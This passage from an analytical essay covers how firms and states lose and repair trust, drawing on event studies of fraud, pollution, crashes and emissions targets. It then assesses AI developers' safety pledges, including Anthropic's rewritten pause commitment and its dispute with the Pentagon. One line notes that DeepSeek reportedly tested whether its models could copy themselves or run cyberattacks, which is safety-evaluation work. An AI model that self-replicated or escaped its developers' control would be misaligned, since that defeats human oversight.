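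A party that has lost trust could persuade people to risk trusting it again by accepting a penalty or outside control. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which offers of penance helped to restore cooperation, as the theory of costly signals would predict. But they also cite work by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan showing that binding contracts can hinder the growth of trust, because people attribute good behaviour to the contract instead of the person. The local board with power to close the nuclear plant may similarly have reassured people by making them less dependent on the managers. In that case, much of their trust could disappear if the board lost its power.

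### The Mayaguez

On 12 May 1975, less than two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship Mayaguez and its crew of about 40. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, urged a forceful response to show that the United States would still defend its interests. On 15 May American marines recovered the empty ship and landed on the island of Koh Tang, where commanders believed the crew was, and aircraft bombed the Cambodian mainland. The crew was elsewhere, and the Cambodians released them that morning. Forty-one American servicemen died, 23 of them in a helicopter crash in Thailand as the force was assembling.

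The episode shows that American leaders thought they could repair a reputation for resolve and would risk lives to do it. Americans approved, and President Ford's rating in the Gallup poll rose by about 11 points. It is much harder to find out whether any foreign government changed its view of American resolve. Nobody knows which challenges would have followed if Ford had negotiated. The Cambodians may also have decided to release the crew before the landing, so the release doesn't show that force worked.

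Observers also had good reasons to learn little from Ford's three-day operation. They knew that he badly wanted to look firm, so even a president with little resolve might have acted as he did. Such a short fight against a weak opponent was a poor test of American willingness to accept losses in a long war, which Vietnam had called into question. Saddam Hussein later based his low opinion of American staying power on retreats such as the one from Lebanon. If *The Credibility Trap* is right that Soviet leaders had never doubted American resolve, Ford was also trying to repair a reputation that was still intact with the audience that mattered most.

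## What firms lose when they break commitments

Changes in reputation are easier to measure for publicly traded firms than for states. Nobody can put a figure on how the Mayaguez operation affected American credibility, but a firm's share price changes within minutes of bad news. Economists use these price changes to estimate how much a firm loses because people trust it less, separately from what it loses in fines, lawsuits and repairs. They find that lost trust accounts for by far the largest part of the loss after accounting fraud, but almost none of it after pollution.

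### How economists measure lost trust

An event study compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return it would probably have had without the news. The difference is called the abnormal return. In the simplest version, researchers use the whole market's return to estimate what the share would have returned without the news.

Suppose newspapers report that a carmaker worth $2 billion has sold cars with faulty brakes. Its shares fall 4% that day while the market rises 1%, so the abnormal return is −5% and the abnormal loss is $100 million. The firm later pays $20 million in fines, $30 million in damages and $15 million to replace the brakes. The remaining $35 million of the loss is the reputational penalty. Economists take it to mean that investors expect customers to buy fewer cars or pay less for them, and expect lenders and suppliers to ask for better terms.

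Because the penalty is whatever is left over, any error in the other figures changes it. If investors expected damages of $50 million rather than $30 million, the true penalty was only $15 million. The faulty brakes may also have been cheaper, so the firm loses some profit by fitting good ones, and the estimate wrongly includes that loss as lost trust. The estimate can also be too low. If investors heard rumours a week before the newspapers reported the story, the shares had already fallen by the day the researchers examine.

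Estimates for a single firm are also noisy. Many shares move by about 2% on an ordinary day, which for this carmaker is $40 million, more than the whole penalty. Researchers therefore average over many firms. With 100 similar cases on unrelated days, random movement in the average shrinks to about 0.2%. Even a precise average measures what investors expect customers and lenders to do, which may differ from what customers and lenders do. It also covers only firms that were caught.

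### Accounting fraud

A listed company commits to publishing accurate accounts, which investors and lenders rely on. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases in which American federal authorities began enforcement action over false or badly kept accounts between 1978 and 2002. Most cases followed a public sign of trouble, such as the firm admitting an irregularity or its auditor leaving. Shares fell by an average of 25% relative to the market on the day of that first news. They fell by an average of 14% on news of an official investigation.

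These falls also include a correction that the brake example left out. False accounts make a firm look more valuable than it is, so its price would drop when the truth came out even if nobody trusted it less. Suppose investors value a firm with $100 million in assets at 1.5 times its assets, or $150 million. If its managers overstate the assets by $10 million, its value rises to $165 million, then falls by $15 million when investors find out. Karpoff and his co-authors call this the readjustment effect. They estimated it by multiplying the assets each firm later wrote off by the usual ratio of market value to assets in its industry.

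There was enough data to break down the losses of 384 firms, which lost 38% of their value on average and $152.5 billion in total.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and class-action settlements | $13.6 billion | 9% |
| Readjustment to the true accounts | $37.4 billion | 25% |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 67% |

For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 firms, so counting only fines would miss most of the punishment for fraud.

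The totals depend heavily on a few very large companies. The mean loss was nearly $400 million, but the median was only $21 million. About one in five firms (78 of 384) had no reputational loss by this calculation.

Some of what the study counts as lost reputation may instead reflect lower expectations of growth. Managers often falsify accounts to hide a business in decline. When investors discover the decline, they may value the firm at 1.2 times its assets instead of 1.5. In the example, that would reduce the firm's value by another $30 million, and the method would count all of it as lost reputation even if everyone trusted the new managers completely. When Karpoff and colleagues raised the ratio they applied to the written-off assets by half, they still found a reputational loss more than five times as large as the legal penalties. But that test doesn't cover a lower valuation of everything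 else the firm owns.

Other choices in the study lower the estimate. Many firms left the stock exchange while their cases were still open, so the study leaves out their later losses. The share of value lost to reputation was slightly higher, at 73%, among the 194 firms that survived, so the result is less likely to come from firms that were already failing.

Reputational losses made up a larger share of total losses for firms that spent money on research or held many intangible assets, though the evidence for both is only borderline. Such firms depend more on promises that are hard to write into a contract. The pattern fits Klein and Leffler's theory that firms keep unenforceable promises only when being trusted earns them extra profit, because these firms have more of that profit to lose.

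A large penalty for those who are caught may still be too small to deter fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds in the United States come to light. At that rate, a firm that inflates its value by a dollar should expect to lose about another dollar in penalties and reputation on average, rather than the three it would lose if caught. Shareholders bear this loss, although managers decide whether to cheat. But managers had a lot to lose too. In a companion study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 93% of the people whom regulators held responsible had lost their jobs by the time enforcement ended.

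### Pollution

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied the same method to pollution and got a very different result. Firms that violated environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value, but only about as much as they paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs. Firms with larger legal penalties lost more value. Investors seem to have estimated the legal bill and added almost nothing for lost trust. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova.

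*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, an earlier working paper by Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), covers 283 cases reported in the Wall Street Journal between 1980 and 1991. In one, a storage tank belonging to Kerr-McGee burst and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma, and local residents sued. In another, New Jersey ordered PPG Industries to pay $31.5 million to clean up after a chromium plant. Shares fell by an average of 1.6% when the newspaper's first report was of an allegation, and by 1.9% when it was of a charge or lawsuit. Firms paid an average of $9.4 million in fines or damages, and $60 million where they had to clean up or change their operations to comply. As with fraud, a few huge cases raised these averages, and the medians were $0.6 million and $8 million.

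*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the 2005 analysis and then applied it to more recent cases. It again found no significant reputational penalty in the earlier period, and found none in the recent one. Share prices fell less in the recent period, although average legal penalties had risen.

A penalty may exist even if it isn't statistically significant. If shares typically move by 3% over two days, the average of 148 cases will be off by about 0.25% through chance. For a firm worth $5 billion that is $12 million, more than the average fine in the working paper. These studies therefore rule out losses after pollution anywhere near those that follow accounting fraud, but not a modest loss of trust.

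### Whether the victims are customers

The usual explanation for this difference is that the victims of fraud can take their business elsewhere. A firm that cheats its customers loses sales, and one that cheats its lenders pays more for its next loan. Lott and colleagues give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, who aren't the company's customers. Its customers get the same product as before and have no direct reason to pay less for it.

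On this account, concern for its reputation keeps a firm only from harming people whose business it needs. If a polluter expects to lose no business, only the fine, then the fine alone has to be large enough to deter the pollution. This is one justification for the US Sentencing Commission's proposals in the 1990s to fine companies more for environmental crimes than for other offences.

The comparison between accounting fraud and pollution isn't a clean test, however, because investors are the main victims of false accounts and economists measure the damage by investors' reactions. Investors may react more strongly to fraud because it harmed them. But in an earlier study of frauds against private parties, including customers and suppliers, Karpoff and Lott attributed over 90% of the losses to reputation. So the penalty doesn't seem to depend on shareholders being the victims.

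Customers might also care about pollution for reasons other than their own safety, and some could boycott a polluter. Others might infer that a firm willing to deceive a regulator would deceive them too. In 1980 prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving false data to the Environmental Protection Agency about how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a river in West Virginia. A customer who follows Skowronski and Carlston's rule, that people can infer a lot from one dishonest act, should trust FMC's other figures less. The average results suggest that too few customers reason this way about polluters to affect the price.

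### Airline crashes

An air crash kills an airline's own customers, so future passengers have good reason to care about it. But they should avoid the airline only if the crash is evidence of how it operates. A pilot's error might be a sign of poor training, while a collision caused by an air traffic controller has little to do with the airline's standards.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared crashes in which the airline was at fault with those in which it wasn't. Share prices fell significantly only after crashes that were the airline's fault. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. Investigators often take a year or more to establish the cause of a crash, so investors must have judged fault from early reports, and on average they were right.

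This is good evidence that investors distinguish between misfortune and carelessness, as Kelley's theory of attribution would predict. Bad publicity alone is unlikely to explain the losses, because both kinds of crash attract plenty of it.

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found a similar effect for aircraft manufacturers, which lost $21.3 million in market value on average when a fatal crash raised doubts about the soundness of the plane itself. Regulation and lawsuits did not account for the whole loss, so Chalk concluded that market forces also encourage safety.

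It is less clear whether these losses are large enough to make airlines safer. In 1988 Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman estimated that an airline lost only about 1% of its value after a serious accident, far less than the harm to the people on board. They also found that crashes hardly affected passenger demand before the government deregulated fares in 1978, and affected it only weakly afterwards. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, accept that airline shares move a great deal after accidents but think this reflects their use as short-term investments and does not directly motivate airlines to become safer.

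### Climate targets that disappeared

Fraud, pollution and crashes make news, but firms also make voluntary promises that few people check. Finnair, the Finnish national airline, had set a target for its carbon emissions in 2020. When the year arrived, the target was missing from its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had replaced it with two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

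In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked what had happened to emissions targets at 1,041 firms. They used data that firms report to CDP, which collects corporate climate disclosures, and included only targets that covered most of a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it buys. They counted a target as having disappeared if the firm kept reporting to CDP but stopped reporting on that target without saying it had been met.

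| Outcome | Firms | Firms whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (60.8%) | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 (8.5%) | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 (30.7%) | 0 |

Some of the 320 firms had replaced their target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others probably dropped a target they expected to miss. Among those with a target for total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, 63% would have missed it. Only 15% of these firms dropped their targets in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain why the targets disappeared.

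Sustainability reports were available for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

Jiang and colleagues found that missing an environmental target had no detectable effect on a firm's share price. Compared with firms that met their targets, those that missed them also saw no significant change in the tone of their media coverage, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Setting a target had earned firms better coverage and ratings, so they could benefit from a promise without a detectable penalty for breaking it.

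The researchers checked several innocent explanations for the lack of a reaction. Investors might have reacted earlier, when firms reported that they were falling behind, or they might have forgiven firms for aiming high or for the pandemic. None of these explained it. The only reaction the researchers found was a lower rating from MSCI, a financial data company, for firms that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures to study, they could have missed some modest effects.

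It is harder to tell whether people would have minded if they had known. The media covered the failures of three firms, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three had admitted in their own reports that they failed. Around the time of the article about each firm, FedEx's shares fell 4.2% relative to expectations and Kraft Heinz's fell 5.8%. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. But the share price changes cover about twelve trading days, and a share that typically moves 1.5% a day will often move 5% over that time by chance.

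Poor detection alone could explain much of the result. In the earlier example of the promise-keeping condition, a firm would resist temptations worth up to 90 if customers always noticed a breach. If they notice only 3 breaches in 88, the limit drops to about 3. Customers can learn of a breach without reading about it in the news, but here even specialist raters didn't react. The firms that received news coverage were also the ones that had been most candid, which gives other firms a reason to say nothing.

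Outside scrutiny seems to help firms meet their emissions targets. Firms met them more often if they received more media coverage about emissions or were in countries with a freer press. But firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price met theirs less often, because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and her co-authors suggest that these firms faced more pressure, so they preferred dropping a target to missing it openly. Firms that set targets in later years also tended to have worse environmental records. If less serious firms are setting targets because nobody checks, a target becomes weaker evidence of good intentions, even when a serious firm sets it.

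### Sharing a reputation with others

When outsiders can't easily tell the members of a group apart, each member's reputation depends partly on what the others have done. In the economist Jean Tirole's model (*A Theory of Collective Reputations*, 1996), people see only part of each member's record, so they infer the rest from what they know about the group.

Suppose cheating shows up on a firm's record 30% of the time. In an industry where one firm in ten cheats, a firm with a clean record has a 93% chance of being honest. In an industry where half the firms cheat, that chance is only 59%, because many of the firms with clean records are cheats who were never caught. If customers deal only with firms they think are at least 75% likely to be honest, a clean record wins customers in the first industry but not in the second. Firms in the second industry then gain nothing by being honest, so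 more of them cheat, which confirms the industry's bad reputation.

Tirole showed that a group's bad reputation can trap newcomers. Customers don't know who belonged to the group during an old scandal, so they also distrust people who joined later. The newcomers find that honesty isn't worthwhile and begin to cheat, so the distrust continues after everyone responsible for the scandal has left. A short campaign against cheating may achieve nothing, because it has to last until enough old members have left for a clean record to be worth having again.

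A firm can still gain from a rival's disgrace if customers switch to it. Whether it gains or loses overall depends on whether customers see the misconduct as typical of the industry, and their view can change.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies then faced much greater public hostility. In the late 1980s, their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

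Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how an accident at one American chemical company affected the share prices of others. They found that accidents hurt other firms' share prices more after Bhopal, and less after the industry set up the Responsible Care programme. Accidents at companies in the programme also did less harm to the rest of the industry. Investors seem to have taken the programme as a reason not to blame every chemical company for one company's accident.

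They may have been too generous. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Michael Lenox used data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to see whether members kept their promises. Members were on average dirtier than other firms in their industry when they joined, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The association didn't expel companies that ignored the codes, and in those years it didn't require independent inspections, so a dirty firm could join for the sake of its reputation and change very little.

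Together, the two studies suggest that an industry can protect its shared reputation with promises that its members don't keep. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared plants in the programme with similar plants outside it, and found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Barnett and King had studied how investors reacted to accidents, so those reactions may have been justified.

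The pattern also fits the earlier contrast between fraud and pollution. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, kill its workers and damage the rest of the industry, so companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents and to press each other to do the same, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The association began to require independent certification in the 2000s, after studies like King and Lenox's showed that the original codes had done little about pollution.

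### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Rüdiger Bachmann and four co-authors, estimates that three other German brands, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, together sold about 105,000 fewer vehicles, worth $5.2 billion, in the United States because of the scandal.

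Their model of car demand separates three effects. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to another German brand, which helped its rivals. Others avoided diesel cars, which hurt any company that sold them. The largest effect was a general loss of enthusiasm for German cars, which hurt rivals that had long profited from the idea of German engineering. The researchers found signs of this loss in social media posts.

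Customers who concluded from Volkswagen's conduct that other German carmakers might be cheating were reasoning sensibly from limited evidence. Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions, though it denied wrongdoing. When people judge a group by one member's conduct, the innocent members lose the most, and they usually can't prove their innocence without letting outsiders inspect them.

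A firm can also respond by behaving better. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* argues that when someone sues an industry leader over pollution, people re-examine the environmental record of similar firms. Those firms then have a reason to pollute less and disclose more.

### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

American nuclear operators built a much stricter system than Responsible Care. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers from other companies. The team grades the plant, and INPO keeps the grade confidential.

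The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO's members believed that another serious accident anywhere in the country could end nuclear power nationwide. The law also requires every other reactor owner to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance.

Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect too, so this fear can't be the whole explanation. INPO also had ways to put pressure on a company that ignored it. At a private meeting each year, its president showed the chief executives how their plants compared, so a negligent executive had to face colleagues who knew how badly his plant was doing. The industry's mutual insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could close a plant.

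The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant's management for years, with little result. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the utility that its reform plans were inadequate because senior management was the problem, and the utility's two top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure had more effect after the shutdown because the utility then needed its peers' approval to recover.

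American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one in 1990. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, since the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

Most of the utilities held regional monopolies in the 1980s, an advantage few other industries share, so a company lost no customers by showing a neighbour how it ran its plant. The AI companies that have signed joint safety accords, by contrast, compete for the same customers. INPO's secrecy also helped, because managers could admit problems to their peers without alarming the public, but it meant that people living near a plant could not find out what grade it had received.

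## What AI developers promised and what they did

AI developers have mostly reported on themselves, whereas American nuclear operators let engineers from other utilities inspect their plants. Outsiders therefore have to judge AI developers' safety pledges from what the companies publish, what former employees tell journalists and, occasionally, what comes out in court. The table groups the main pledges by their status on 7 October 2026.

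| Outcome | Pledge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Anthropic, 2023: add stronger safeguards once a model might help people make biological weapons | Added them in May 2025 |
| Kept | Anthropic, before 2026: no use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Refused to drop the limits in February 2026, and lost Pentagon business |
| Kept, by its own account | OpenAI, 2025: apply safeguards even during development to a model at its "Critical" level | Paused some work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 |
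| Kept late | Google, 2023: publish reports on significant new models | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks after release, in April 2025 |
| Kept late | xAI, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Published a draft on time and the final version in August 2025 |
| Kept late | Anthropic, 2023: test models every three months | Finished one round in 2024 three days late |
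| Rewritten before a test | Anthropic, 2023: define the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Rewritten before a test | Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Made to depend on competitors in February 2026 |
| Rewritten before a test | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: similar pause pledges | Weakened by mid-2026 |
| Broken | Eight of the 20 companies that signed at Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Had none in December 2025 |
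| Probably broken | OpenAI, 2023: give 20% of its computing power to alignment research | Never delivered, according to people who knew the team |
| Impossible to check | Sixteen companies, 2023–24: protect model weights | Eleven had published no evidence by the end of 2024 |
| Impossible to check | Seventeen Chinese companies, 2024: test models before and after release | Few published results |
| Too early to judge | Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026: let outside evaluators work inside the company | No evaluator publicly reported by 7 October |
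| Too early to judge | Six companies, September 2026: internal controls and outside auditors | The government named an official in October |

### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models before release, protect model weights and report what their models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024 about keeping these commitments.

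The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from the original text. For the commitment on risks to society, for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored 1 on a question if its own documents showed it had kept the promise, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

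The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. On that commitment's three questions, the sixteen companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, since the details could help thieves. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, news reports or outside tests. A company may therefore have good security and still score zero, or score one because it described itself flatteringly. The scores also cannot show whether signing changed what any company did.

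The wording also made the commitments harder to judge. The first seven signatories promised in July 2023 to apply them to models more powerful than any already released, so a company well behind the leaders could have released several new models before the commitments covered any of them. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the condition to models more powerful than each company's own best.

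Google was late in meeting the commitment on public reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April. The delay was short, but it came when people outside Google knew least about the model. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public was already using it. In August 2025 Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety pledges.

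Anthropic itself reported two smaller lapses. Its log of changes to its safety policy includes an October 2024 admission that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic 2026). It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. Outsiders would probably never have learned of either lapse if Anthropic had not reported it.

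### The missing frameworks

The companies that signed at Seoul promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, eight of the 20 had none in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, lists two of those eight, Mistral and Z.ai, as still having none in June 2026. This is the clearest breach in the record, because the promise had a deadline and anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

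Publishing a document is also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to keep, and a company that does so may still choose weak safeguards or ignore its own thresholds. xAI published its draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The institute's reviewers found that even the newer version had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

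DeepSeek and Alibaba have no framework either, but they didn't sign the Seoul commitments. They were among 17 Chinese companies that promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. Because it did not publish the evaluations, outsiders cannot confirm whether it kept its promise.

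### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over four years. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power.

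Unlike most AI pledges, OpenAI's promise contained a number, but outsiders didn't know how much computing power the company had or how much the team received. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. The testimony makes a breach likely, but proving it would require the company's records.

The promise also became easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because the 20% referred to the computing power it had in July 2023. If its computing power tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. This makes the reported failure to keep the promise worse.

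### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause is the best-documented case, because the company keeps old versions of its policy online. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to apply the safeguards they required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

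In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic also ruled out a possible future excuse, writing that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

The company kept its promise at the first serious test. In May 2025 it introduced its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, though it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards include software that screens questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

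Anthropic loosened two of its commitments in the two months before it introduced the level 3 safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It withdrew that promise on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. On 14 May it also reduced the kinds of insider that its level 3 security had to protect against. Anthropic announced both changes and gave reasons for them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed its rules because they were badly designed or because they were inconvenient.

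The pause pledge was still in force that month. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, the company was reporting that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence.

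Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The promises to delay are now in an appendix and depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
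| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean roughly a model that could double the pace of AI progress. The appendix does not oblige it to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Pausing would set Anthropic back most in that situation, which is also the one that worried many people who wanted a firm promise. In April 2026 the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to do so.

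### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher safety levels on its own. It cited a judgement by RAND, a research organisation, that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

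Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company does little good if its competitors build the same system a few months later. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the pledge anyway. By its own account, it had hoped then that governments and other companies would join it by the time the hard choices came, and it had since lost that hope. The pledge was weaker than it looked because it depended on that hope.

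Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the new policy, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers weren't making similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Anthropic had encouraged that impression by calling the policy a public commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an outside analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

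The revision also showed a limit of California's Senate Bill 53, which has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so it might be able to violate its scaling policy without breaking the law.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers harshly criticised Anthropic's rewrite in July 2026. One wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pause pledges. OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and a reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pledge. If each company will hold back only when the others do, none has promised to stop first. The institute noticed the same condition in the companies'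 calls that year for an option to slow down, which would apply only if developers in several countries agreed to stop together.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute kept each reviewer's grades confidential. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to modify.

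These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, including the C+ that put Anthropic first. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because readers can compare the old and new policies themselves. Anthropic promises to delay in two of the situations in the appendix, so a reviewer was wrong to describe it as promising only to consider a pause. A better criticism is that Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough for those promises to apply.

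### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it rewrote the pause pledge, Anthropic refused to drop two other limits, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said that a private company could not dictate how it used its tools in an emergency, as S&P Global reported in *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

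On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk, which also bars defence contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, arguing that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

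Courts have ruled both for and against the government. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked both measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026). She found that the government had given the company no notice or chance to respond, and that the record showed no sabotage, according to internetcases' summary of her opinion, *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic* (2026). In August she ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. But the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

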